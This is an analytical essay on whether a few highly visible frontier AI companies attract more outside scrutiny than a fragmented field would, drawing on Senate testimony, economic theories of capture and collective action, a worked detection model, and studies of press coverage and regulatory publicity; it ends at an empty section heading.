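# Whether a few highly visible AI firms attract more scrutiny than a fragmented field

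## The claim, the companies and the forms of scrutiny

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Few companies can afford to do this, and several of those that can are household names. Some people think this helps oversight, because journalists, legislators, regulators and plaintiffs know which companies to watch. Others would rather trust a fragmented field, in which many companies do comparable work and none dominates. Scrutiny here means outside examination of a company's conduct by people who can publicise that conduct or question, sue or penalise the company. The dispute affects which companies a safety law should cover and whether governments should welcome new competitors at the frontier.

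### The argument and its rival

At a US Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, Senator Cory Booker asked whether corporate concentration in AI was a worry. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied that it had both benefits and dangers, and that one benefit was having fewer companies to "keep a careful eye on" at the leading edge (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*).

The reasoning behind that remark starts with watchdogs' shortage of time, money and expertise. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, warned that companies would "run circles around" any new agency that lacked its own scientists. It also takes effort to learn who runs each company, how its models work and which former employees will talk. Outsiders can do this for five companies, but if there are a hundred, they will probably skip most of them.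 Fame also helps, since editors will run stories about ChatGPT that they would never run about an unknown product, and a company with a valuable name has more to lose from a scandal.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a legal version of this claim in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They want frontier AI law to apply to large developers, identified by a measure such as annual research spending, rather than to particular models or uses. They count five to ten such firms in the United States. They argue that covering more firms could distract regulators from the gravest risks when government has little technical expertise to spare. Their proposal takes the industry's current structure as given, so someone could accept all of it and still prefer to have thirty frontier developers.

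Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, sat beside Altman at the hearing and made much of the opposing case. He feared "a kind of technocracy combined with oligarchy". He also feared regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules or the regulator to serve its own interests. In this case, the rules would be so burdensome that only the big companies could comply. The Civitas Institute argues that capture becomes easier as the market gets smaller. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) argues that "good intentions are not a governance system", while granting that many leaders of frontier companies are thoughtful people.

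The opposing case also rests on information. Where many companies do similar work, a rival can test a competitor's product and publish the faults, and an unhappy employee can find work elsewhere. When there are only a handful of companies, it is easier for all of them to stay silent. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, worries about a "digital monoculture" of near-identical systems with the same blind spots, and also describes how AT&T invented the answering machine and the speakerphone but kept both off the market because it feared for its existing business. This came to light through a federal antitrust settlement in 1956. AT&T was highly visible, since it ran the country's long-distance telephone monopoly. The parallel is loose because AT&T was hiding inventions, not hazards, but it does show how much a famous company can hide until someone forces it to disclose.

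*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating AI, and that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body. By October, the leading companies were building a national structure to govern themselves, according to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Those who think concentration increases scrutiny can argue that the companies are few enough to agree on outside testing, but sceptics can reply that such a small group can also write its own rules.

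A concentrated industry might draw more scrutiny and also be better at withstanding it, in which case the net effect is what matters. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, an economist's summary of research on the AI market, warns of unprecedented economic and political power in few hands, but also accepts that safety may require some central control.

### Who builds frontier models

The number of frontier developers depends on where one draws the line. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by an AI investor, described the frontier in October as a race between three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Looser measures give more. The table below combines three of them:

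- Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that the five best-resourced American developers used at the end of 2025, expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips.
- Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists the developers whose best model scored above 50 in July on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests.
- Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the top tier in March on Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

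| Company | Country | Computing power, Dec 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Intelligence Index, July 2026 | Arena rating, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | US | 1,743,000 | 59 | 1,481 |
| Google DeepMind | US | 1,583,000 | – | 1,494 |
| Anthropic | US | 1,190,000 | 60 | 1,503 |
| Meta | US | 996,000 | 51 | – |
| SpaceXAI (earlier xAI) | US | 615,000 | 54 | 1,495 |
| Moonshot AI | China | – | 57 | – |
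| Z.ai | China | – | 51 | – |
| Alibaba | China | – | – | 1,449 |
| DeepSeek | China | – | – | 1,424 |

A dash means only that the company was not on that list. The rankings change quickly: Google is absent from the July column, but by October Benaich had it among the top three. Nine companies have a fair claim to be at or near the frontier, and a generous count reaches about a dozen. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* adds ByteDance and MiniMax to the notable Chinese developers, and Fortune (2026) reported that Meituan, known for food delivery, said it had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on Chinese chips.

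The present frontier includes both very visible developers and much less visible ones. Moonshot AI, for example, had the third-best model on the Intelligence Index in July, but most American legislators probably could not have named the company.

The long tail consists of the many small AI companies alongside the few large ones, and most of them do a different kind of work. Epoch AI's *AI Companies Documentation* separates developers that train their own models as a core business from application makers such as Anysphere and Perplexity, which build products on other companies' models. Fine-tuners fall between the two. They take an existing model, often an open-weight one that anybody can download, and train it further for some purpose. Other companies train small models from scratch, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, which scored 20 on the Intelligence Index in November 2026.

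The frontier's lead over everyone else is partly a lead in time. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, while matching it six months later is cheap. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports a similar lag in hacking skill. In October 2026, the best open-weight model matched the best closed models of six or seven months before. If that holds, watching a few leaders closely gives perhaps half a year of warning before similar abilities reach many people whom nobody is watching. That is useful, but it is less warning than Altman's remark might suggest.

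### What each form of scrutiny can do

Outsiders have seven main ways to examine an AI company, and their powers differ a good deal.

- The press can compel nothing. Reporters rely on leaks, public documents and talkative employees, but what they reveal often sets the other forms in motion.
- Public ratings, in which an outside group grades companies against a list of criteria, compel nothing either. They reveal what each company has disclosed and, by comparison, what it has left out.
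- Outside evaluators test the models themselves. Ordinary customer access is enough to study a released product. For unreleased models and internal records they usually need the company's consent.
- Legislators can question executives in public, and a committee with subpoena power can demand documents and sworn testimony.
- Regulators can require reports, inspect and fine, within whatever powers a statute gives them. California's SB 53, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains, makes the most advanced developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.
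- Litigants can obtain internal documents through discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, and a court can award damages or order a company to change what it does. Damages mean little against a judgment-proof company, one with too few assets to pay them.
- Rival developers have the skill to find faults in a competitor's product and a motive to publicise them, but no power to demand anything.

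Visibility probably matters most for forms of scrutiny that depend on an audience, such as press coverage and congressional hearings. A reporting duty applies to every company the law covers, whether or not anyone has heard of it.

### Attention, information and conduct

People who say that large AI companies face more scrutiny may mean that outsiders pay them more attention, that outsiders learn more about them, or that the companies behave better as a result. Each of these can happen without the others.

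OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the largest and most closely watched AI developers, yet Stanford HAI found that they no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems. Published safety results are also sparse. AI News, summarising the same report, noted that most entries in the report's table of responsible-AI benchmarks were empty, and that only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two benchmarks. Companies test for safety internally but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. This doesn't show that obscure companies disclose more, but it does mean that a count of headlines or hearings is a poor measure of what the public knows.

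Outsiders can also learn about a company with little help from it. Epoch AI's researchers learned about the chips and priorities of six Chinese developers by collecting more than 1,600 of their job advertisements. To do this, the researchers needed ingenuity and a reason to study those companies.

Changes in conduct are even harder to trace to attention. At the 2023 hearing, Altman called a licensing system like the one for nuclear reactors "a great analogy" for AI. Two years later, Fortune (2025) reported, he was back before the Senate asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". California enacted the first American law on frontier AI safety in September 2025, more than two years after the 2023 hearing, which was one of the most prominent on the subject. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight state attorneys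 general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over alleged harm to minors. The suit is a form of attention and may yield information if it reaches discovery, but only a change to the product, whether ordered by a court, agreed in a settlement or made out of caution, would count as conduct.

How much scrutiny a company receives also depends on whether it is measured in total or per user. OpenAI has around one billion users, according to Epoch AI. If an app with one million users attracts one critical investigation in a year, OpenAI would need a thousand to receive as much scrutiny per user. A company can therefore dominate the news and still be under-examined for its reach. The number of users is also only a proxy for risk. Altman told the senators that "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model", and a tool for designing pathogens would deserve close examination even if it had only fifty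 customers.

### Comparing companies is not comparing industries

Much of the evidence on this subject compares large and small companies as they exist today. These comparisons do not show that an industry of a few large companies would get more scrutiny than an industry of many smaller developers. OpenAI gets far more scrutiny than a small app maker, but small companies go unwatched partly because reporters and investigators are following the large ones. If the large companies broke up, those reporters and investigators would have to follow other companies.

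Suppose watchdogs can together carry out 100 investigations a year, divided evenly among frontier developers. Each developer gets 25 if there are four of them and two if there are fifty. Moving from four to fifty cuts scrutiny per company by 92%, but the industry as a whole receives the same amount. Scrutiny per user also stays the same if the same public uses the same products.

If getting to know each company takes half an investigation's worth of effort, four companies use up two of the 100 investigations and fifty use up 25, leaving 98 for the concentrated industry and 75 for the fragmented one. Other adjustments are just as plausible. Famous companies might increase the total because readers and voters care about them. Fifty competitors might increase it by informing on one another, and a few very rich companies might reduce it through lobbying. The answer depends on the size of these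 effects, which a comparison of OpenAI with an app maker doesn't measure.

The average level of scrutiny can also mislead. If one reckless frontier developer could cause a catastrophe, the scrutiny of the least-watched developer is what matters, and in a field of fifty developers some would probably receive none. This seems to me the best reason to take the argument for concentration seriously, even if total scrutiny stays the same.

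The summer of 2026 provides limited evidence of how readily watchdogs redirect their effort. Artificial Analysis counted two developers above 50 on its index in early June and six by mid-July, and it had tested and ranked the newcomers within days of their launches. At least one kind of outside evaluation therefore reached newly capable developers quickly. But benchmarking a released model takes few resources and needs nobody's permission, a field of six is much less fragmented than a field of fifty, and two of the newcomers, Meta and SpaceXAI, were already well known.

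Even specialists who count large models start with the companies they know. When Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of the arithmetic used in training, it reviewed the recent releases of seven well-known companies exhaustively and looked at other organisations only briefly. It scanned public benchmark tables for high scores to find lesser-known developers, so it may have missed any that published no scores.

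A fragmented frontier is also easily confused with the long tail of smaller companies below a concentrated one. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates the development of models, the provision of AI services and the control that users have over what the systems do. A few companies can develop the models while thousands sell services built on them, roughly as they do now. In a fragmented frontier, dozens of companies would each train models as capable as the best. Those companies would be richer, more dangerous and more interesting to reporters than today's app makers, so the neglect of app makers is only weak evidence of how much scrutiny a fragmented frontier would get.

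The better comparison holds the technology fixed and varies the number of developers. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* does this for a related question: what would change if a single project to build artificial general intelligence replaced several. It argues in part that changing the number of projects also changes how they deal with one another. For scrutiny, those dealings include what rivals reveal about each other, which a study of a single company cannot capture.

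### Evidence that could settle it

Nobody has broken up the frontier AI industry to test the claim, so the evidence is indirect. Economic theory can show the direction of the incentives, but seldom their strength. Natural experiments, in which an outside event changes a company's size or press coverage but nothing else, can show whether visibility changes conduct, though most come from other industries. The text of a law shows who must disclose what, but not whether anyone enforces it. Counts of articles, hearings and lawsuits measure attention, but they compare companies rather than industries.

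Case histories of obscure firms can show the detection lag, the time between the start of a harmful practice and its first exposure. They are a biased sample, because practices that nobody exposed leave no case history. DeepSeek, which became famous in January 2025, allows a comparison of one developer before and after it became visible. Banking and social media bear more directly on the question. Both have seen displacement, the movement of an activity from closely watched companies to less watched ones, so they offer some evidence of whether scrutiny follows the activity. Records of lobbying and of what rival developers have exposed bear on the two effects that the case for a fragmented field relies on most.

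## What economic theory predicts

Economists have several reasons to expect watchdogs to concentrate on large, famous companies. They also expect a small group of companies to organise well and bend the rules in its favour. These theories predate modern AI and predict opposite effects on scrutiny, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. A simple economic model can show how large each would have to be to outweigh the other.

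### Why prominent firms might draw more scrutiny

The political cost hypothesis, from accounting research, holds that prominent firms suffer more political interference, such as extra regulation and public criticism. Watts and Zimmerman (1978), in *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards*, built it into a model of corporate lobbying. The model predicts that large companies will support an accounting change that lowers their reported profits, because high profits at a famous company attract politicians' attention. They tested this on companies' comments to the US accounting standards board about a proposal to adjust accounts for inflation, and the comments were consistent with the prediction. However, this is evidence of what managers feared, and managers may misjudge how much scrutiny their companies face.

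The hypothesis predicts that political costs grow faster than firm size. Gillette, Polk and Stinson, in *Targets of Convenience?*, quote Watts and Zimmerman's view that these costs depend on firm size "even as a percentage of total assets or sales". A company with $10 billion in sales should therefore bear more than 100 times the political cost of a company with $100 million. If that is right, splitting a large company into 100 pieces reduces the industry's total scrutiny as well as the scrutiny of each piece.

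Researchers have mostly studied how firms behave when they expect scrutiny, and have rarely checked whether firms receive it. Gillette and colleagues checked this for US federal contractors from 2013 onwards. They inferred the tax authority's attention from how much firms discussed it in their annual reports, and from how often uncertain tax benefits ended in a settlement instead of lapsing unexamined. Firms with the largest government contracts got more tax scrutiny, even after the researchers adjusted for firm size and opportunities to avoid tax. For other regulators, larger contracts were mostly associated with less scrutiny. Gillette and colleagues suspect that contractors are easy for tax inspectors to find and too dependent on the government to resist much. On that account, an agency short of staff picks the firms that are easiest to examine, even if others are riskier.

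Fixed costs also favour large targets. A reporter who spends a month getting to know a company can use that knowledge in a dozen stories if the company is large, but perhaps in only one if it is small. The same applies to inspectors. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) separates enforcement costs that stay the same however many people break the law from those that rise with the number of offenders. A similar distinction matters for AI, because concentration saves watchdogs only the costs that recur with each company. They need to learn only once how developers train language models, whether there are five developers or fifty.

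Newspapers seem to give large industries their own reporters, who build up contacts, while editors assign stories about small industries ad hoc (Guo, Macaulay and Song, 2023, *The Allocation of Corporate News*). A fragmented AI industry of the same total size as a concentrated one would presumably still have specialist reporters.

Those reporters still need readers. Guo and colleagues collected 375,627 articles about companies from three American newspapers between 1990 and 2021. The largest tenth of firms appeared roughly ten times as often as any other tenth, and the pattern held within industries. The companies at the top were household names such as General Motors and Microsoft, which may interest people who don't otherwise read business news. *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (Miller, 2006) found that the press similarly favoured frauds that would interest a broad readership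 and that cost less to identify and investigate. Unlike fixed costs, audience demand can increase total scrutiny as well as affect which firms receive it.

### Policing five firms or a hundred

Basu and Dixit (2017), in *Too Small to Regulate*, argue that concentration helps regulators. They imagine 100 burger outlets and inspectors who visit at random and always spot a violation. An outlet that cheats doubles its profit, but loses all of it if an inspector visits. If each outlet is a separate firm, cheating pays unless the chance of a visit is at least one half, so the government needs 50 inspectors.

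Suppose instead that one company owns all 100 outlets and forfeits the profit from every outlet if an inspector catches a single violation. Cheating at one outlet would gain the company one outlet's profit but risk the profit from all 100, so one inspector is enough to keep every outlet honest. Six inspectors would be enough for five chains of 20 outlets each.

This result comes from the size of the penalty, not from fame. A small firm has little to lose, and courts face the same difficulty with judgment-proof firms. The government also saves effort because a large company's managers police their own outlets. Basu and Dixit concede that courts may be unwilling to take a whole company's profit for one violation. They also weigh cheaper regulation against the harm from weaker competition, and in their example of a burger industry with 1,000 outlets, the best number of chains is 16. In *Too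 Small to Regulate*, a World Bank blog post on the same work, they write that "small may be beautiful, but large is transparent", though they deny making a general case for large firms.

The model fits AI loosely. A frontier developer has several different products instead of 20 identical outlets, and no inspector can count on spotting every dangerous practice. The threat to take a company's profits is also a weak deterrent if the company isn't profitable.

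### Why a few firms might resist scrutiny better

Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why large groups often fail to defend their shared interests. Suppose a $10 million lobbying campaign would kill a rule and save an industry $100 million. If the industry has five equal firms, each gains $20 million, so any one of them would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. If it has 100 equal firms, each gains only $1 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone, and each would rather let the others pay. Members of the public have even less incentive to pay for a campaign to keep the rule, because there are millions of them and each would lose very little without it.

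Olson thought this explained why business had so many lobbyists in Washington. Most industries had few enough firms to organise voluntarily, and a very large firm with an interest of its own was a "group of one" that needed no allies. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. But Olson thought an industry tends to have disproportionate power over questions that particularly matter to it, and not necessarily over broad national ones. Frontier developers should therefore find it easier to shape the details of a reporting rule than to win a public argument about whether AI is safe.

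Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can help political parties get the votes and money they need, and in return it may want subsidies, protection from new competitors, help against substitute products or controlled prices. Stigler pointed out that the American aviation regulator had not let a new trunk airline start since 1938. As ProMarket (2021) explains, he took from Olson the idea that compact groups of producers beat scattered consumers. People now call what Stigler described regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase in the article.

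A captured regulator might keep holding meetings and inspecting companies but find less, so the change could be missed by counting its activities. Capture can also remove the rivals who would have exposed the incumbents, and even a well-designed rule made in good faith can have this effect. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the Dodd-Frank reforms, which were meant to make American banks safer but had costs that led many smaller banks to leave the market.

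Stigler offered the link between concentration and capture only as a plausible conjecture, and much of his evidence of capture comes from occupations and industries with thousands of members. Lawyers, physicians and pharmacists all won licensing laws that kept competitors out. The number of federally licensed trucking firms in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, although the amount of freight they hauled grew immensely. Small firms also benefited from political decisions. When the government allocated oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. A fragmented AI industry might therefore capture its regulator too, and small developers might win exemptions out of proportion to their size.

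Law and McLaughlin found in *Industry Size and Regulation* that American states regulate larger industries more heavily, but their evidence did not support theories in which firm size, or the distribution of firm sizes, affects the amount of regulation. If prominent firms attracted regulation, or small groups of firms warded it off, one might expect some sign of either effect in their results. But the two effects could be cancelling out, and the amount of regulation is a poor guide to how well it is enforced or whom it benefits.

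### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose every firm in an industry has one hidden practice that the public would want to know about. Watchdogs again divide 100 investigations a year evenly among the firms, but each investigation now has only a 5% chance of finding the firm's practice.

Suppose each firm has one hidden practice, and watchdogs split 100 investigations a year evenly among the firms, each with a 5% chance of exposing the practice. With five equal firms, each gets 20 investigations. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of detection is about 64%. With 100 firms, each gets one investigation and the chance of detection is 5%. The fragmented field produces more scandals, about five a year compared with three, because watchdogs there never find the same practice twice. But it also leaves about 95 practices hidden, compared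 with about two in the concentrated industry.

Now suppose that rivals can expose one another. Let n be the number of firms, k the number of investigations each firm gets, q the chance that one investigation succeeds, and r the chance that any one rival exposes a given firm during the year. If all these chances are independent, then

detection = 1 − (1 − q)^k × (1 − r)^(n − 1)

The table gives the chance of detection for several values of n and r, with q held at 5%.

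| Firms (n) | Investigations per firm (k) | No help from rivals | r = 0.1% | r = 1% | r = 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20 | 64% | 64% | 66% | 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 40% | 41% | 45% | 50% |
| 20 | 5 | 23% | 24% | 36% | 47% |
| 50 | 2 | 10% | 14% | 45% | 66% |
| 100 | 1 | 5% | 14% | 65% | 87% |

At r = 2% the ranking reverses, with detection at 87% among 100 firms and 67% among five. At r = 0.1% detection is still much more likely in the concentrated industry, at 64% compared with 14%. The break-even r is about 1%. With 100 firms instead of five, each firm faces 19 fewer investigations but has 95 more rivals, so each extra rival must make up for a fifth of an investigation. Each investigation has a 5% chance of detection, and a fifth of that is 1%.

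The middle rows are probably more relevant to AI, where a frontier of ten or 20 developers is easier to imagine than one of 100. Going from five firms to 20 means 15 fewer investigations of each firm and only 15 more rivals. To make up the loss, each added rival would have to be as effective as a full investigation (r = 5%). At r = 2%, detection falls from 67% to 47% and doesn't return to 67% until the industry has about 51 firms. A moderately fragmented industry can therefore have a lower detection rate than either extreme.

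### Where the assumptions might fail

The investigations are probably not independent of one another. If 20 reporters call the same former employees, their 20 investigations may detect only as much as five independent ones, which would cut detection in the five-firm industry from 64% to 23% before counting rivals. Rivals also miss some of the same things as each other, and a company that follows the same hidden practice as its competitor has a good reason not to expose it.

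When many firms in a fragmented field share a practice, the field can be easier to scrutinize, because finding the practice at one firm puts all the others under suspicion. A 2005 study by Erik Lie, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, found that many companies were misstating the dates of their stock option grants (University of Iowa, 2021). A *Wall Street Journal* series then built on the study and made the practice public. The chance that at least one of 100 investigations succeeds is over 99%, whether watchdogs spread them over five firms or 100. The number of firms therefore matters much less for industry-wide practices than for a secret at one company.

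The watchdogs' budget may not be fixed either. Guo and colleagues found that the three newspapers ran fewer articles about listed companies after the late 1990s, mainly because there were fewer listed companies. Coverage per company stayed roughly stable, whereas a fixed budget would have meant more coverage for each company that remained. If the number of investigations per company were also stable, each of 100 AI developers would get 20, and the concentrated industry would lose its whole advantage. But mentioning a company takes much less work than investigating it, so this evidence is only suggestive.

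Governments can also let inspection budgets grow with the industry. *The Financing of Safety Controls* (Marette, 2007) models inspections to prevent industrial accidents, funded by taxes and fees. In the model, the government inspects only some firms when their number is fixed, but all of them when firms can enter and leave freely. A legislature could fund an AI regulator this way, though the press and outside researchers would need other funding.

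The work of getting to know each company makes little difference in this model if it takes less than a whole investigation. With the earlier figure of half an investigation per company, a firm in the five-firm industry gets 19.5 investigations and a firm in the 100-firm field gets half of one. The gap is still 19 investigations, so the break-even for r stays at about 1%. If getting to know a company took a whole investigation, watchdogs would use their entire budget getting to know the 100 firms and have nothing left for examining them, so in practice they would ignore most of them.

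Equal harm per firm is a bigger assumption. Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?*, argues that the benefits of regulation generally grow in proportion to the size of the regulated firm. If harm also grows in proportion to size, each of the 100 firms does a twentieth as much damage as each of the five, and the percentages in the table are the right comparison. But a small developer with a very dangerous model could do as much damage as a large one, in which case the number of undetected practices matters more than the percentage. At r = 2%, about 13 practices go undetected among the 100 firms and fewer than two among the five, even though the detection rate is higher in the fragmented field. Comparing numbers instead of percentages raises the break-even value of r from 1% to about 4%.

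r probably falls as firms multiply. An engineer at one of five frontier developers may know people at the other four and use all of their products, but nobody could follow 99 competitors that closely. If each firm can watch only four others, each is watched by four rivals on average, however large the industry is. With r = 2% for those four and zero for everyone else, detection among 100 firms is 12%, compared with 67% among five. Fragmentation improves detection only if the total scrutiny each firm receives from rivals grows with the number of firms.

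Regulatory capture would lower q, the chance that each investigation succeeds, in the concentrated industry. Ignoring rivals, q would have to fall from 5% to about 0.26% before detection among five firms fell to 5%, the level in the fragmented field. That would be an extraordinary degree of capture, especially since reporters and plaintiffs can still pursue a company that has won over its regulator. If rivals help with detection, a much smaller drop in q could change which industry has the higher detection rate.

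### What the evidence can estimate

Counts of articles, hearings, official inquiries and lawsuits can show how watchdogs divide their effort among today's companies, which gives a rough idea of k. It is harder to establish whether their total effort can grow, but DeepSeek's sudden fame offers one test, as do the shifts of lending to non-banks and of online speech to fringe sites. Records of who exposed misconduct in AI and other industries can put loose bounds on r.

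Estimating q requires knowing how many practices watchdogs have missed. CJR's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007) reports that the American press was first to allege fraud at about five of more than 5,000 public companies a year, but nobody knew how many of the rest were committing fraud. Detection lags partly solve this problem. If the yearly chance of detection is 64%, a practice stays hidden for about a year and a half on average, and if it is 5%, for 20 years. Long lags at obscure firms would fit the low figures in the table, although the true average would be even longer if it included practices that nobody ever finds. Lobbying records show how much companies spend on influence, but measuring capture would also require evidence that investigations found less because of that spending.

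## Measured effects of size and publicity on company behaviour

Newspapers concentrate their coverage on the largest companies, unlike the watchdogs in the worked example, which divided their investigations evenly. *The (Mis)Allocation of Corporate News* (Guo, Macaulay and Song, 2025), which updates their newspaper study, found that the largest tenth of listed American firms received more than 85% of the coverage, while most firms received none. On average, a firm in the largest tenth received about 50 times as much coverage as a firm outside it.

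A company's industry explained only about 4% of the variation in article counts, so the gap has little to do with which industries are newsworthy. Within industries, companies that spent more on research and development relative to their assets got less coverage. This is mildly worrying for AI, where a company with many researchers and few customers could build something dangerous.

Coverage was also more unequal than sales, which fits the political cost hypothesis that attention grows faster than size. But an article may just report the share price, and large companies differ from small ones in too many ways for a simple comparison to show how attention affects them. Better evidence comes from events that changed how closely outsiders watched a company without changing the company itself much.

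### Joining the S&P 500

The S&P 500 is a stock-market index of about 500 leading American companies, chosen by a committee. Joining makes a company better known but no larger. Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2023), in *Does greater public scrutiny hurt a firm’s performance?*, studied 659 additions between 1997 and 2017. They matched each new member with two companies of similar market value in the same industry that had not joined, and compared them from four years before the addition to four years after. The table shows the changes at new members relative to the matched companies.

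| Measure | Change after joining |
| --- | --- |
| News stories about the company | up 12% |
| Views and downloads of its financial filings | up 17.9% |
| Shareholder proposals | up 18.9% |
| Chance in a given year of a letter from the markets regulator querying its filings | up 3.8 percentage points |
| Return on assets | down 1.3 percentage points |
| One-year share return, compared with similar stocks | down 3.9 percentage points |

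Federal lawsuits against new members increased too, although the statistical evidence for that is weaker.

Fame seems to explain these changes better than index membership itself. Google searches for a company rose by almost 19% in the month it joined the S&P 500, but barely changed for companies joining the Russell 1000, a less famous index. Profitability also fell most at the companies that gained the most attention, and growth in index fund ownership did not account for the fall.

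Because the comparison holds company size roughly constant, it is fairly good evidence that visibility attracts regulators and plaintiffs, but poor evidence about conduct. Revenue relative to assets did not change significantly, but expenses rose. Bennett and colleagues suggest that managers in the public eye avoid aggressive cost cuts that might cause controversy, which hurts shareholders but may benefit workers and customers. However, the extra money could equally have gone on lawyers and public relations, which would produce the same fall in return on assets.

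Moist (2026) describes research which found that even positive press coverage of climate action can hurt the financial performance of companies that already pollute little. If something similar is true in AI, a careful developer might prefer to keep quiet about its safety work.

Companies also copied other index members more after they joined. Before joining, a company raised its own investment by $0.29 for every extra dollar that its industry peers in the index invested, and after joining it raised it by $0.74. New members read those peers' filings more closely and appointed more directors who had served at S&P 500 companies. They also spent less on acquisitions, which Bennett and colleagues think may reflect more resistance from regulators. Among frontier developers, copying could spread a good safety practice quickly, but it could also create the shared blind spots that Corrigan worries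 about. A developer that copies the others is also harder to single out for criticism.

A 12% rise in coverage is small compared with a fifty-fold gap, and a company about to join the S&P 500 is already fairly well known. The effects might be very different for a company that goes from unknown to famous.

### When the local newspaper closes

Taking scrutiny away is a more direct test of whether it restrains misconduct. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, studied listed companies' local sites, such as factories and shops, after a daily newspaper closed. Over the next three years, recorded violations at those sites rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, compared with sites where no newspaper had closed. More than half of the violations in the data concerned workplace safety, and others involved pollution, fraud and discrimination.

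Heese and colleagues studied 33 newspaper closures, which affected 1,357 sites in 49 counties. A town's decline might both close its newspaper and lower its safety standards, so they checked for this in several ways. One test used the spread of Craigslist, a classified-advertising website that took income from local papers but had no obvious effect on factory safety. The closures that followed Craigslist's arrival also led to more violations. When the researchers assigned closure dates at random, the effect vanished. They also found that toxic releases rose by about 18%, a figure that doesn't depend on inspectors detecting violations.

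The increase in violations came mainly from larger companies and from those that local newspapers had covered heavily. Perhaps well-known companies care about publicity and obscure ones don't, or perhaps the obscure ones had no scrutiny to lose. In a fragmented AI industry, reporters who spread their effort across fifty small developers will waste much of it if those developers ignore publicity. But the developers might respond well to coverage if they have merely lacked it until then.

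The evidence from newspaper closures can't settle this. The difference between larger and smaller companies was only weakly significant, and the smaller ones were not very small, as average assets in the sample were $27 billion. Guo and colleagues have some evidence that publicity affects small firms, but they measured investment, which rose most at small companies after press coverage and hardly at all at the largest. Coverage probably helped the small companies by informing investors about them, so this doesn't show that critical coverage would make them behave better. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that small companies are indifferent to the press.

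Heese and colleagues also raise the possibility that each company moved some of its misconduct to places that had lost a newspaper. If so, the measured effect would overstate the increase in total misconduct.

### Publicity that reaches other companies

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace-safety rules in much of the United States. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of workplaces in 2016. In 2009 OSHA adopted a national policy of issuing a press release whenever the penalties at a site exceeded $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Where the cut-off was $40,000, a site with a $41,000 penalty was probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that OSHA issued a press release about it.

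Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cut-off to measure how publicity about one site affected others. One press release improved compliance as much as 210 additional inspections would have. Johnson estimated 40 or more in a 2017 draft, so the exact number deserves some caution, but even the lower one is large. Other sites in the same sector within five kilometres of the publicised site had 73% fewer violations, and also had fewer accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection.

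*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that nearby sites improved after bad publicity only in areas where unions were strong. This is probably because bad publicity gives workers something to bargain with, and unions help them use it.

Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that the press releases also worked by prompting more tips about unsafe workplaces. They studied more than a million tips sent to OSHA. After 554 press releases, tips about sites in the same industry and county rose by about 15%. The extra tips led to roughly 172 more inspections, which uncovered more violations, and injuries fell over the following two years.

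Tips increased significantly only when a news outlet picked up the press release, and the increase disappeared after about six months. It was strongest far from OSHA's offices, where inspectors visited less often. Publicity may therefore be most useful where official oversight is thin, as long as the publicity is renewed.

In the worked example, an investigation affected only the company investigated. If exposing one company also improves its peers, the case for a fragmented field is stronger, because watchdogs don't need to expose all 100 companies. Exposing one company would warn 99 others in a field of 100, but only four in a field of five.

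However, publicity deters other companies only if they believe they could be next. OSHA chose which sites to publicise by the size of the penalty, and any poultry plant could incur a large enough one. A little-known AI developer that reads about a lawsuit against OpenAI may reasonably conclude that plaintiffs prefer to sue OpenAI. The union result is another reason to doubt that the effect would carry over to AI, since few AI engineers belong to unions, although their scarce skills may give them other ways to put pressure on an employer.

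### Better conduct or better presentation

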